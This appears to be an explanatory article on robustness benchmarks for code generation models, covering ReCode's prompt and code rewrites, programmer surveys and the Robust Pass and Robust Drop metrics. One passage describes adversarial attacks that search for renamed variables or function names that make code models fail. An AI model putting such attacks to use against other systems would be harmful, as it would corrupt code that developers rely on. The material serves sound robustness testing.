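# Robustness benchmarks that rewrite prompts and partial code for code generation models

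## What does it mean to test a code model on rewritten prompts?

Robustness benchmarks for code generation measure whether a language model that solves a programming task still solves it after someone changes how the task is written. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), the best-known benchmark of this kind, gives an example with CodeGen-16B, a code model with 16 billion parameters from the same year. The model received the first line of a Python function called `remove_lowercase`, a sentence asking for a function that removes lowercase substrings from a string, and three examples, such as "PYTHon" becoming "PYTH". It completed the function correctly, with a line that keeps only the capital letters. The researchers then renamed the function `removeLowercase`, in the first line and in the examples, and changed nothing else. This time the model wrote code that converts the whole string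 to lowercase instead of removing the lowercase letters.

Both names follow common conventions, and a programmer would read them as the same. The renaming is a *rewrite*, a change to a prompt or to code that should leave the task the same. Each rewritten version is a *variant*, and the benchmark's own wording is the *original prompt* (ReCode's term is "nominal"). Other papers call rewrites perturbations, transformations or mutations. A rewrite of text preserves meaning if the new text describes the same function, and a rewrite of code does so if the new code behaves identically on every input. ReCode has more than thirty types of rewrite, which alter the task description, the function name, the layout, or a partial solution that the model has to finish.

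### HumanEval and MBPP

A code generation benchmark is a collection of programming tasks with an automatic way to check the answers. The model reads a prompt and writes a program. Software then runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the right ones. Each of these checks is a unit test, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all the unit tests for its task. ReCode builds on two of these benchmarks, both from the summer of 2021.

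*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced OpenAI's HumanEval benchmark together with the Codex model. OpenAI wrote the benchmark's 164 Python tasks by hand because the public code used to train models already contained solutions to many existing problems. Each prompt consists of a *function signature*, which gives the function's name and inputs, and a *docstring*, which describes at the top of the function what it should do. Most docstrings also include a few example inputs and outputs. The model writes the rest of the function without being shown the unit tests, which average 7.7 per task. The tasks vary widely in difficulty. The 12-billion-parameter Codex had a 0.9 chance of correctly adding one to every number in a list, a 0.17 chance of summing the odd numbers in even positions, and a 0.005 chance of undoing a simple scrambling of letters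 in groups of three.

MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) is Google's collection of 974 Python tasks for entry-level programmers. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, asked crowdworkers with basic Python knowledge to write a short description, a solution and three tests for each task. The descriptions are usually one sentence long and vary in quality. One task is to find "the number of squares in a rectangle", with no indication of which squares count. The team later checked and edited 426 of the tasks by hand, and on 100 tasks that appear in both versions, model performance rose from 63% to 79%. This gives an idea of how much an MBPP score depends on clear wording and sensible function signatures, although it wasn't a robustness test because some edits changed the task itself.

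MBPP's original prompts contain the task description followed by all three tests, as *Dr. Boot* (2025), a study of models that repair their own programs, also points out. ReCode presents the tasks in the same layout as HumanEval, with a signature, a docstring and examples. Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues had used a similar layout at Amazon a few months earlier in *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (2022). When a rewrite garbles the description, a model may still work out the task from the examples. It could also write code that fits only those examples. Austin and colleagues checked for this and found that, with occasional exceptions, solutions also passed further, unseen tests.

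### Pass@k, greedy decoding and sampling

The usual score on both collections is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k generated programs passes the unit tests. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generate n programs for a task, where n is at least k, and count the number c that pass. They then compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and average the result over all tasks. C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b things out of a, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs in which every program fails.

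Suppose a model writes five programs for a task and two of them pass. For k = 1 the formula gives 2/5, or 0.4. For k = 2 there are ten possible pairs, and three of them contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Chen and colleagues avoid calculating pass@2 directly from pass@1 as 1 − (1 − 0.4)², which gives 0.64, because this method's estimates are too low on average. In their experiments n was 200 and k went up to 100. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one program per task and 70.2% with a hundred, though these figures are now only of historical interest. Work on rewritten prompts mostly reports pass@1. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) calls it the de facto standard and explains that it matches the case where a developer accepts the model's first suggestion.

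How the model chooses its words also affects the score. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Under *greedy decoding*, it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt leads to the same program. Under *sampling*, it draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. Greedy decoding corresponds to a temperature of zero. For one Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, where more varied programs help because only one in a hundred has to work.

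The choice between greedy decoding and sampling matters for a robustness test. Suppose a model solves a task half the time under sampling. If it writes one program for the original prompt and one for an exact copy, the two outcomes will differ half the time. Wang and colleagues therefore use greedy decoding in their main comparisons, so that a changed outcome can be traced to the changed prompt. However, a single greedy program cannot show whether the rewrite sharply lowered the model's chance of success or only changed which of two almost equally likely tokens ranked first. When greedy decoding is not an option, evaluators can repeat the runs instead. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents, which call a model many times while they read and edit files. It runs each agent repeatedly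 on both the original code and its variants, and reports confidence intervals for the difference.

### Why unit tests make the scoring easier

Robustness is much harder to score for prose than for code. If a model summarizes an article differently when the request is reworded, someone has to decide whether the new summary is worse or only different, and readers will disagree. Automatically comparing the output with a reference answer does not settle this, and for code it can mislead. When Chen and colleagues scored Codex's programs with BLEU, which counts short sequences of words shared with a reference text, wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones.

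Unit tests check what a program returns, regardless of how the program or its prompt is written. The inputs and expected outputs for the lowercase task stay the same whether the docstring has a typo, the function has a new name or the layout uses tabs. The same tests therefore work for every variant, except that after a renaming they have to call the function by its new name. Five variants of each HumanEval task make 820 prompts, none of which needs new expected outputs.

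The method assumes that the rewrite leaves the task unchanged, which has to be checked separately. It is also limited by gaps in the tests. For example, CodeGen's accepted answer to the lowercase task keeps only capital letters, so it would also delete digits and spaces. The three examples don't reveal this error because they contain only letters. Such gaps distort comparisons between prompts less than they distort absolute scores, because tests that miss an error on the original prompt will usually miss the same error on a variant.

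Tests that are too narrow are a greater worry, because a variant may lead the model to a different but correct program. A narrow test will reject that program and make the model look fragile. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, describes OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source projects. The audit covered tasks that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

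### Random and adversarial rewrites

There are two ways to choose the variants. One is to fix a rule, such as swapping neighbouring letters with a probability of 5%, and apply it randomly. The other, which researchers call adversarial, is to search for a rewrite that makes a particular model fail, using feedback from that model to guide the search.

*Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) uses a model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would shift the output, to search for edits that cause errors. In one case, renaming a variable from `destination` to `scsqbhj` made the model choose the wrong variable in a different part of the code. Attacks of this sort turned a given prediction into a wrong one 94% of the time. The attacked models predicted names, a much narrower task than writing functions. Later attacks also targeted code generation. *Security of Language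 Models for Code* (2024), a survey, describes RADAR-Attack, the adversarial counterpart of the `removeLowercase` example. It needs no gradients and searches for function names that resemble the original in appearance and meaning but cause the model to write incorrect code.

ReCode uses random rewrites. Wang and colleagues explain that an adversarial search makes it hard to keep the variants natural and often takes more computation. Random variants also do not depend on the model under test, so Wang and colleagues could publish one fixed set of rewritten HumanEval and MBPP prompts for everyone to use. A separate search against each model would test each one on different prompts.

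Random rewrites don't measure how badly a model might do against a determined adversary. Mahmud and colleagues say explicitly that their random variants measure an average loss, and that an adversary who picked the worst variants could only cause a larger one. ReCode gets closer to the worst case, though its five random variants for each type of rewrite are still far from a search for it. It counts a task as solved only if the model solves all five, a measure called Robust Pass.

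Random rewrites are not necessarily realistic. ReCode includes only changes that its developers expect in ordinary work, such as typos and switches between naming styles, but they chose the list themselves. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NLPerturbator*, object that earlier studies of code models used almost arbitrary rewrites, and they asked people who program with language models which rewrites were realistic. Mahmud and colleagues deliberately include unrealistic changes. Some of their randomly placed rewrites are ordinary tidying-up, but others add decoys that few programmers would write, such as a function that never runs but has a name mentioned in the bug report. A failure on a variant with a decoy is better evidence of how an agent handles misleading code than of how it handles everyday differences in style.

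### From single functions to whole repositories

The main steps from 2022 to 2026 were these:

- **October 2022, several programming languages:** Athiwaratkun and colleagues applied standard text rewrites to MBPP tasks converted from Python into other languages, and called the result the first robustness benchmark for code generation.
- **December 2022, single functions in depth:** ReCode, from an overlapping team at Amazon, kept to Python but added rewrites of function names, layout and half-written code; Wang and colleagues published it at the ACL conference in July 2023.
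- **June 2024, surveys of programmers:** *NLPerturbator* drew on 52 valid survey responses and kept the 18 of 25 types of text rewrite that a majority thought could occur in practice.
- **August 2026, whole repositories:** Mahmud and colleagues rewrote code across entire software projects and asked agents to fix real bugs in them.
- **September 2026, repositories rewritten for each evaluation:** Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, gave agents a new version of a familiar project at test time, to separate skill from memory of public code.

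Benchmarks moved to repositories as models improved. In ReCode's experiments, CodeGen-16B solved 30.5% of the original HumanEval prompts. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that current frontier models score 95% or above on both HumanEval and MBPP, and attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the datasets. ReCode's published scores therefore show how models performed in 2022. The top score on SWE-bench Verified is now also close to the ceiling, at 97% as of September 2026 according to *Beyond Passing Tests*.

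In the repository studies, the prompt is a bug report, and the agent can explore and edit the project's files. As with single functions, the same tests apply to the original project and every variant of it. For each task, some tests fail until the bug is fixed, and others pass from the start and must keep passing.

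## How are docstrings, function names, formatting and partial code rewritten?

Wang and colleagues say ReCode has more than thirty types of rewrite but describe 28 in detail: ten for docstrings and six each for function names, formatting and partial code (a half-written solution for the model to finish). A program applies one type at a time, producing a separate version of the benchmark for each.

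The MBPP task `remove_Occ` can illustrate all four families. The function takes a string `s` and a character `ch` and must remove the first and last occurrences of `ch` from `s`. Given "hello" and "l", it should return "heo".

### Docstrings

The ten docstring rewrites come from NL-Augmenter, an open library of programs that alter English text. The table shows their effect on another MBPP docstring, for a function that finds "all words which are at least 4 characters long" in a string.

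| Rewrite (ReCode's name) | What it does | Probability | Part of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ButterFingers | Replaces a character with a similar one | 0.05 per character | "ar leasy 4 characters" |
| SwapCharacters | Swaps two neighbouring characters | 0.05 | "at elast 4 chraacters" |
| ChangeCharCase | Capitalizes letters | 0.35 | "fUnctiOn to find All woRds" |
| Whitespace | Adds or deletes single spaces | 0.1 to add, 0.05 to delete | "which are" runs together |
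| SynonymSubstitution | Replaces a word with a synonym | 0.35 | "in a chain" for "in a string" |
| SynonymInsertion | Adds a synonym next to a word | 0.35 | "find discover all words" |
| EnglishInflectionalVariation | Changes plurals and verb forms | Random words | "Writes a functions to found all word" |
| TenseTransformationPast | Puts sentences in the past tense | Always applies | "words which was at least" |
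| TenseTransformationFuture | Puts sentences in the future tense | Always applies | "words which will be at least" |
| BackTranslation | Translates into German and back | Always applies | "all words in a string at least 4 characters long" |

In the docstring of `remove_Occ`, the letter swap could turn "remove" into "remvoe".

Wang and colleagues kept the typo rate low so that the text would still look natural. The docstring in the table has 78 letters, so a rate of 5% gives about four typos, and the published example has three. They kept the library's much higher default of 0.35 for capital letters, although most of the people who judged the results thought such text possible but rare. Fewer words change than the synonym rate of 0.35 implies, because the program often finds no word that it may replace.

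These settings largely determine how hard the test is. *Code Roulette* (2025), a study of how prompt changes affect generated code, raised the typo rate in steps. As the rate rose from 0 to 0.6, the programs quickly became less similar to those generated from the unchanged prompts. At high rates, the prompts were essentially unreadable. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a robustness test from Meta that covers several kinds of benchmark, sets the default chances of altering a word and altering a character to 0.5 each. A model's performance loss from "typos" in Brittlebench therefore can't be compared directly with its loss from ButterFingers in ReCode.

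Some words in a docstring are also part of the code, and changing them could change the task. Wang and colleagues give the example "Create a list a[][]", which a letter swap could turn into "Create a list [a][]". To prevent this, ReCode runs the tree-sitter parser on the prompt together with the benchmark's reference solution to list the names of functions, variables and types. The docstring rewrites skip every word on that list, which for `remove_Occ` includes `s` and `ch`. Parsing the solution too catches names that the docstring mentions before any code in the prompt uses them. As a side effect, an ordinary English word such as "list" stays unchanged when it is also the name of a type.

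The list does not protect technical terms that are absent from the code. ReCode takes its synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups English words by meaning. "Chain" is a reasonable synonym for "string" in general English but the wrong word in a programming task, so a model that fails on this variant may have been misled by the changed description.

### Function names

ReCode's six function-name rewrites split a name into words, change the letters or words, and put the name back together. For `find_char_long`, Wang and colleagues list these results:

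- **naming style:** `findCharLong`
- **typo:** `finf_char_long`
- **swapped letters:** `find_cahr_long`
- **changed capitals:** `finD_chaR_long`
- **changed word forms:** `found_chars_long`
- **synonym:** `discover_char_long`

The change of naming style would turn `remove_Occ` into `removeOcc`.

As in the `removeLowercase` example, the program changes the name everywhere in the prompt, so a misspelled name is misspelled consistently and the code remains valid. This differs from a typo in a sentence, where the surrounding words are usually still correct. The original name never appears in the prompt, but the full task description does, so the model could in principle ignore the name.

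### Partial code

Programmers often ask a model to continue a function that they have already begun. HumanEval and MBPP have no such prompts, so ReCode creates them from the reference solutions. If a solution has k lines, the program adds the first k/2 lines to the prompt, rounding down, and the model has to write the rest. For `remove_Occ`, the added lines remove the first occurrence of the character. In slightly shortened form, they are:

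```python
for i in range(len(s)):
    if s[i] == ch:
        s = s[:i] + s[i+1:]
        break
```

The model still has to write the code that removes the last occurrence.

A task is easier when the prompt includes half of the solution. CodeGen-16B solved 54.9% of the HumanEval tasks when given half of the solution, compared with 30.5% when it had to write the whole function. Wang and colleagues therefore compare results on the rewritten partial code with results on the same partial code before the rewrite, rather than with results on the benchmark's original prompts.

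Three of the six code rewrites come from NatGen, a 2022 project that trained a model to turn unnatural code into natural code. The first switches between the two main kinds of loop, `for` and `while`. Applied to `remove_Occ`, it gives:

```python
i = 0
while i < len(s):
    if s[i] == ch:
        s = s[:i] + s[i+1:]
        break
    i = i + 1
```

The `for` loop fixes its number of iterations at the start, but the `while` loop rechecks the length of `s` on every iteration. This makes no difference here because both loops stop as soon as they shorten `s`.

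Operand swapping reverses a comparison, so `a < b` becomes `b > a`. The third rewrite from NatGen inserts dead code, either a loop that runs zero times or an `if` block whose condition is always false. The program fills the inserted block with statements from nearby code, which makes it look like it belongs there. In the HumanEval task `change_base`, the inserted loop contained `return ret` and came at the end of the partial code, so the model had to continue directly after a return statement that would never run.

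The other three rewrites rename the variable that appears most often in the partial code, which is `s` in `remove_Occ`. They differ only in how they choose the new name. One hides every occurrence of the variable and uses CodeBERT, an earlier model trained on code and English, to suggest names for each gap. It then picks the name with the highest total score, in this case `lines`. The second always uses `VAR_0`, and the third makes up a name from letters and digits, such as `z5`.

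Wang and colleagues consider CodeBERT's names the most natural, and the names do look that way, but `lines` suggests a list of text lines, while `s` is a single string. `VAR_0` looks less natural but doesn't suggest anything false. The three methods therefore test slightly different things, even though none of them changes what the program does.

### Formatting

The six format rewrites also use the prompts with partial code. One turns the docstring into comments, as in `remove_Occ`, where a `#` at the start of each line replaces the quotation marks around the description. Another changes the indentation from spaces to tabs, or from tabs to four spaces. A third splits the longest line of code in two. The other three insert blank lines: at random places, between the docstring and the code, or after the last line of code.

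Formatting changes leave every instruction in place, but a blank line added after the partial code comes right where the model starts to write and may look like the end of a block. Wang and colleagues show a HumanEval task in which adding only this blank line made CodeGen-16B continue a chain of conditions incorrectly.

### How many variants does each task have?

ReCode includes one variant of each deterministic rewrite, such as changing a sentence to the past tense, because the result is always the same. It includes five variants of each random rewrite, which can choose different letters, words or lines each time.

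| Family | Random rewrites | Deterministic rewrites | Variants per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 7 | 3 | 38 |
| Function name | 5 | 1 | 26 |
| Partial code | 4 | 2 | 22 |
| Format | 1 | 5 | 10 |

These totals follow from the descriptions of the individual rewrites. Renaming with CodeBERT is counted as deterministic because its description includes no random step, although Wang and colleagues do not say whether it is deterministic or random. Some variants may be identical. For example, the partial code of `remove_Occ` contains only one loop, so all five random attempts to switch a loop must choose the same one.

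When ReCode combines the results for a family, it counts a task as solved only if the model succeeds on every variant in that family. The model therefore has 38 chances to fail each task for docstrings and 10 for formatting, so part of the gap between two families' scores can come from the number of variants. Scores for single types of rewrite are easier to compare, as long as both types have the same number of variants.

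### Asking programmers which rewrites are realistic

To prepare the survey behind *NLPerturbator*, Chen and colleagues collected 43 papers on the robustness of language models. Two of the researchers independently listed the types of rewrite in these papers, added some from their own experience, and merged their lists into 25 categories. All 25 apply to the English description, so the study has no counterpart to ReCode's changes to function names or code.

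The researchers then sent the survey to contacts at companies including Microsoft, Ericsson and Huawei, and asked them to pass it on. They received 57 responses and dropped five from people who had never generated code with a language model. For each category, respondents saw an example and said whether it could occur in practice: "Yes", "No" or "Not sure". Chen and colleagues kept the 18 categories for which "Yes" was the most common answer:

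- **additions:** extra spaces between words, extra spaces inside words, repeated words and repeated letters
- **deletions:** missing letters, prepositions, articles or spaces
- **edits:** keyboard typos, extra capitals, synonyms, and changes to verb endings, between active and passive verb forms, or between word classes
- **swaps:** neighbouring letters or neighbouring words in the wrong order
- **paraphrases:** a reworded sentence, or a question in place of an instruction

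Approval ranged from 96.2% for replacing a word with a synonym to exactly 50% for repeating a word and for swapping two neighbouring words. Respondents rejected seven categories, including attached web addresses, random symbols in the middle of words and three ways of scrambling letters. They also rejected synonym insertion, one of ReCode's ten docstring rewrites. They approved several kinds of change that ReCode lacks. For example, its docstring rewrites never drop a letter or an article, although people often do.

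The survey shows which changes programmers recognize as possible, but it gives little evidence of how often each one occurs. A mistake that someone has seen once gets the same "Yes" as one they make every day. The respondents had only 3.6 years of experience on average, and the researchers reached them through their own contacts. Real prompts from users of coding tools would be better evidence of frequency, though they would not come with unit tests.

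Chen and colleagues used the respondents' comments to make the rewrites more realistic. One respondent thought that people repeat only short words, as in "to to", so the program repeats only words of up to three letters. Another said that missing letters are less likely in very short words, so the program now removes letters only from the inside of words with at least three letters. Keyboard typos follow the standard QWERTY layout, so an "r" can become "e", "d", "f" or "t". The number of changes in each category is the number of possible places for that change multiplied by a fixed rate, with a minimum of one, so every prompt should differ from the original.

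Most respondents (45 of 52) said that several kinds of change could appear in the same prompt. When asked for examples, they named 80 different combinations. Chen and colleagues kept the three that came up more than five times. Each combines keyboard typos with one other change: extra spaces between words, repeated letters or missing letters. The program applies both changes at half their usual rate. ReCode tests each rewrite separately.

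A program may carry out an approved category of rewrite badly. Two of the researchers read all the automatic rewrites of HumanEval and of the 427 hand-checked MBPP tasks, and corrected the faulty ones before testing any model. This makes their prompts more reliable than unchecked automatic rewrites, but the checking and correcting must be repeated for every new benchmark.

### Variants from word vectors and language models

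A program can also choose replacement words by measuring how close they are to the original word. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) uses GloVe, a collection of word vectors based on how often words appear together in a large body of text. Words used in similar ways have similar vectors. The program replaces one word in the description with one of its nearest neighbours, then two words, and so on. It sorts the resulting descriptions by their distance from the original and gives them to the model in that order.

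The test stops at the first variant for which the model writes a program that behaves differently from its original one. The distance to that variant, averaged over all tasks, measures how much the wording can change before the program's behavior changes. It can't be compared with ReCode's scores because it isn't a pass rate. It also doesn't measure whether the original program was correct.

Paul and colleagues leave out spelling mistakes because software could correct them automatically. They keep words that don't fit the sentence, because users might choose a wrong word too. The neighbours of "character" in GloVe include "protagonist", and one variant asks for a program to "replace a specified protagonist while another character". Few programmers would write this by accident, so a model that responds with a different program gives little evidence of fragility. The method relies on sorting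 to place such variants after a more reasonable one on which the model has already failed.

Language models can avoid many of these bad substitutions because they take the whole sentence into account. NLPerturbator used an OpenAI model for one of its categories, turning instructions into questions. Later studies have models write all of their paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase eight benchmarks, including HumanEval, in three ways: with different words, with a different sentence structure, and without any fixed rule. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to write five paraphrases of each of the 427 hand-checked MBPP tasks. It studied contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data, but the same paraphrases could serve in a robustness test.

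The main advantage of paraphrasing with a language model is variety, because the model can reorder the whole request, whereas a synonym program exchanges single words. The model can also recognize "string" as a technical term and follow conditions written in plain English. In the contamination study, the model was told not to change the programming language or lose precision. It was also told to write all five paraphrases at once, so that it could make them clearly different from one another.

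However, these conditions can also make the prompts better than those that people write. Real requests are often vague, and a model that must avoid ambiguity will not reproduce that vagueness. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), which paraphrased general benchmark questions rather than coding tasks, even instructed its model to turn sentence fragments into natural, complete text. A study that uses such instructions can show whether models handle different well-written prompts, but not whether they handle careless ones.

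Romanou and colleagues' results fit this concern. On their six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful word-level change, such as typos or extra spaces, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5%, while the most harmful paraphrase lowered it by only 0.4%. Some open models occasionally did better on paraphrases than on the original questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may be robust to rewording, or that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier when paraphrasing them, by standardizing the language and writing in a style that suits models. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, still lost 5.7% on the most harmful paraphrase, so model-written variants are not easy for every model. Comparing these paraphrases with human-written ones would help settle the question.

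In the 2025 study, the model refused to paraphrase 31 of 53,966 questions, mostly because of explicit language or sensitive content. That is too few to affect the results, but a benchmark about computer security might lose more. Repeated runs can also produce different paraphrases. The contamination study set the temperature to 1.0, so repeating its tests requires the stored paraphrases as well as the instructions.

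Some researchers use paraphrases to check individual answers rather than to compare models. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes metamorphic prompt testing, which has a model write programs for several paraphrases of a task, runs them on random inputs and compares their outputs. Different outputs suggest that at least one program is wrong, so the method doesn't need a reference solution.

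### Other programming languages

Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, extended ReCode from Python to Java, C++ and JavaScript. They started from HumanEval-X, which contains the HumanEval tasks in several programming languages. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) also takes its Java and C++ tasks from HumanEval-X.

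The docstrings are in English in every version, so the ten text rewrites needed no changes. A Python parser can't find the names in a Java program, so Rabbi and colleagues built the list of protected words with a separate tree-sitter parser for each language.

Function naming conventions differ by language, so the change of style does too. The C++ tasks join words with underscores, as Python does, and the rewrite puts their names in camel case, as in `getPositive`. Java and JavaScript already use camel case, so their names are rewritten with underscores, as in `get_positive`. The program also has to know the convention to split a name into words before it can replace one with a synonym. The synonym can still be wrong for the context, as when `getPositive` becomes `catchPositive`.

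For partial code, new rules find the function's header, description and body in each language. The program must locate these parts before it can cut the solution roughly in half and apply the loop switches, dead code and new variable names.

Formatting depends even more on the language. Python may need a backslash to split a line, while Java, C++ and JavaScript accept a new line between most parts of a statement. Indentation is part of Python's grammar, but in the other three languages it only helps the reader. Rabbi and colleagues kept the switch between tabs and spaces anyway, to see whether models react to it.

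Each of the 28 rewrites has five variants per task, for a total of 140. The extra variants add nothing for deterministic rewrites, because all five are identical and the model should give the same answer to each with greedy decoding.

Rabbi and colleagues also translated the unit tests. They wanted stricter tests than those in HumanEval-X, and took them from EvalPlus, an extended version of HumanEval. EvalPlus exists only in Python, so they converted the inputs and outputs to matching types in the other languages. For example, a Python list became an `ArrayList` in Java and a `vector` in C++. They removed tests that could not work in other languages because they relied on Python lists that mix numbers and text or on Python integers of unlimited size. They also corrected reference solutions that failed the new tests. The final collection averages more than 700 tests per task in each language,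 compared with about seven in HumanEval-X.

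## How is the worst-case pass rate computed?

With greedy decoding, the model writes one program for each variant of a task, and the task counts as solved only if every program passes the unit tests. Robust Pass (RP) is the share of tasks solved this way. Failing on one variant out of five lowers the score as much as failing on all five.

ReCode computes two more scores from the same results. Robust Drop (RD) compares RP with the ordinary pass rate, and Robust Relative (RR) counts the tasks whose outcome changes in either direction. All three scores have versions for sampling, where the model writes several programs for each prompt.

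### Robust Pass

The score's full name is RPₛ@k, where s is the number of variants of a task and k is the number of attempts. A third number, n, is how many programs the model writes for each variant. Wang and colleagues group these programs into n rounds. Round 1 contains the first program for every variant, round 2 contains the second program for every variant, and so on. A round succeeds only if all s programs in it pass. If r of the n rounds succeed, the score for the task is

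RPₛ@k = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. This is the formula for pass@k with successful rounds in place of successful programs.

Suppose a model writes four programs for each of three variants, with these results:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Variant B | pass | fail | pass | pass |
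| Variant C | pass | pass | pass | fail |

Only round 1 succeeds, so RP₃@1 is 1/4, although the model passes three times out of four on each variant.

The grouping is arbitrary, because nothing connects the second program for variant A with the second program for variant B. If the three failures had fallen in the same round, the score would have been 3/4. The average over all orders is 3/4 × 3/4 × 3/4, or about 0.42. RP at k = 1 therefore estimates the chance that a model would solve every variant with one fresh attempt at each. Evaluators could avoid the dependence on order by multiplying the variants' pass fractions.

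When k is greater than 1, RP estimates the chance that at least one of k complete rounds succeeds, which is much harder than solving every variant within k attempts. If a model has a 0.5 chance of success on each of five variants, a complete round succeeds one time in 32, so RP₅@10 is about 0.27. The chance that the model solves each variant at least once in ten attempts is 0.995, which matters more to a programmer who tries again after a failure. The two quantities are the same at k = 1, the value Wang and colleagues use for their main results and Rabbi and colleagues use in their extension of ReCode to other languages.

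A low RP can partly result from random variation, since the worst of several attempts is usually below average even if the prompt never changes. In *WebCompass* (2026), a benchmark for building web pages, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 67.0 to 53.6 when only the worst of four attempts at the same prompt counted.

### Robust Drop and Robust Relative

RD expresses the gap between the ordinary pass rate and RP as a fraction of the ordinary pass rate:

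RDₛ@k = (pass@k − RPₛ@k) / pass@k

A model that solves 60% of the original prompts and has an RP of 45% has an RD of 25%.

RD can be negative because RP covers only the variants, not the original prompt, and a model may fail a task as first written but solve every variant of it. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, solved 17.6% of the MBPP tasks with partial code. After the program swapped the two sides of a comparison, GPT-J solved every variant of 21.1% of the tasks, for an RD of about −20%. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025), which reuses ReCode's scores, incorrectly gives the range of RD as 0 to 1.

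RR counts changes in both directions. With greedy decoding, its formula is

RRₛ@1 = (losses + gains) / N

where N is the number of tasks. A loss is a task that the model solves on the original prompt but fails on at least one variant. A gain is a task that it fails on the original prompt but solves on at least one variant. Wang and colleagues include gains because a model whose success depends on the wording is arguably not robust, even when the new wording helps.

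Under sampling, each round also includes one program for the original prompt. The evaluator counts the rounds with a loss and the rounds with a gain, applies the pass@k formula to each count, and adds the results.

### A worked example with CodeGen-16B

For example, Wang and colleagues tested CodeGen-16B-mono, the version of CodeGen-16B specialized in Python, on HumanEval docstrings with greedy decoding. They report an ordinary pass rate of 0.305, an RP of 0.128, an RD of 58% and an RR of 35.4%.

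HumanEval has 164 tasks, so we can convert these scores to counts. The model solved 50 tasks on the original prompts and 21 on every variant. The difference of 29 tasks is 58% of 50. An RR of 35.4% means 58 tasks changed in one direction or the other.

The number of losses follows if no task failed on the original prompt and then passed on every variant. In that case all 21 tasks behind the RP score were among the 50 that the model had solved originally, so it lost 29. The other 29 changed tasks must be gains:

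| Original prompt | Variants | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | Solved on all | 21 |
| Solved | Failed on at least one | 29 |
| Failed | Solved on at least one | 29 |
| Failed | Failed on all | 85 |

The published scores don't show whether the assumption is exactly true. Each exception would add one loss and remove one gain, so one exception would change the counts to 30 losses and 28 gains. There were probably few exceptions, because each would have to be a task that failed on the original but passed on about 38 variants.

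The model therefore gained about as many tasks as it lost, but RD reflects only the losses. It solved 79 different tasks, almost half of the benchmark, at least once across the original prompts and the variants. One failure among 38 variants is enough for a loss and one success is enough for a gain, so the counts describe the worst and best results and don't show whether rewording a prompt would help a user as often as it would hurt.

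The calculation needs no assumption for a rewrite with only one variant. After the change to the past tense, CodeGen-16B still solved 50 tasks, for an RD of zero. Its RR was 7.3%, or 12 tasks, so it must have lost six tasks and gained six others, which left its pass rate unchanged. After translation into German and back, it solved 40 tasks and 18 outcomes changed, so it must have lost 14 tasks and gained 4.

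### Combining the rewrites in a family

The RP of 0.128 covers all ten docstring rewrites together, or 38 variants per task. Wang and colleagues also report a separate score for each rewrite. Converted into tasks, the results for CodeGen-16B are:

| Docstring rewrite | Variants | Tasks solved on all variants | RD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future tense | 1 | 51 | −2% |
| Past tense | 1 | 50 | 0% |
| Plurals and verb forms | 5 | 44 | 12% |
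| Translation into German and back | 1 | 40 | 20% |
| Inserted synonyms | 5 | 37 | 26% |
| Swapped letters | 5 | 34 | 32% |
| Replaced synonyms | 5 | 33 | 34% |
| Typos | 5 | 31 | 38% |
| Capital letters | 5 | 29 | 42% |
| Added or deleted spaces | 5 | 29 | 42% |
| All ten together | 38 | 21 | 58% |

No single rewrite lowers the score as much as the whole family does. The most harmful ones leave 29 tasks solved, and the other rewrites remove eight more. Reporting that "docstring changes cut performance by 58%" would therefore be misleading, because 58% is the drop for the whole family.

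The failures also overlap heavily. About 21 of the 50 originally solved tasks survived all ten rewrites, whereas only about two would have if failures under different rewrites were independent. The losses for each rewrite add up to at least 138, spread over about 29 tasks, so a lost task failed under nearly five of the ten rewrites on average. CodeGen-16B seems to have solved one group of tasks only narrowly, so that many different changes could make it fail, and a smaller group reliably.

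One rewrite can also determine the score of a whole family. On the partial code from HumanEval, CodeGen-16B had an RP of 0.159 for all six code rewrites together and the same RP for dead code alone, so the other five made no difference to the combined score. A reader who saw only that score might conclude that the model also had trouble with renamed variables and rewritten loops.

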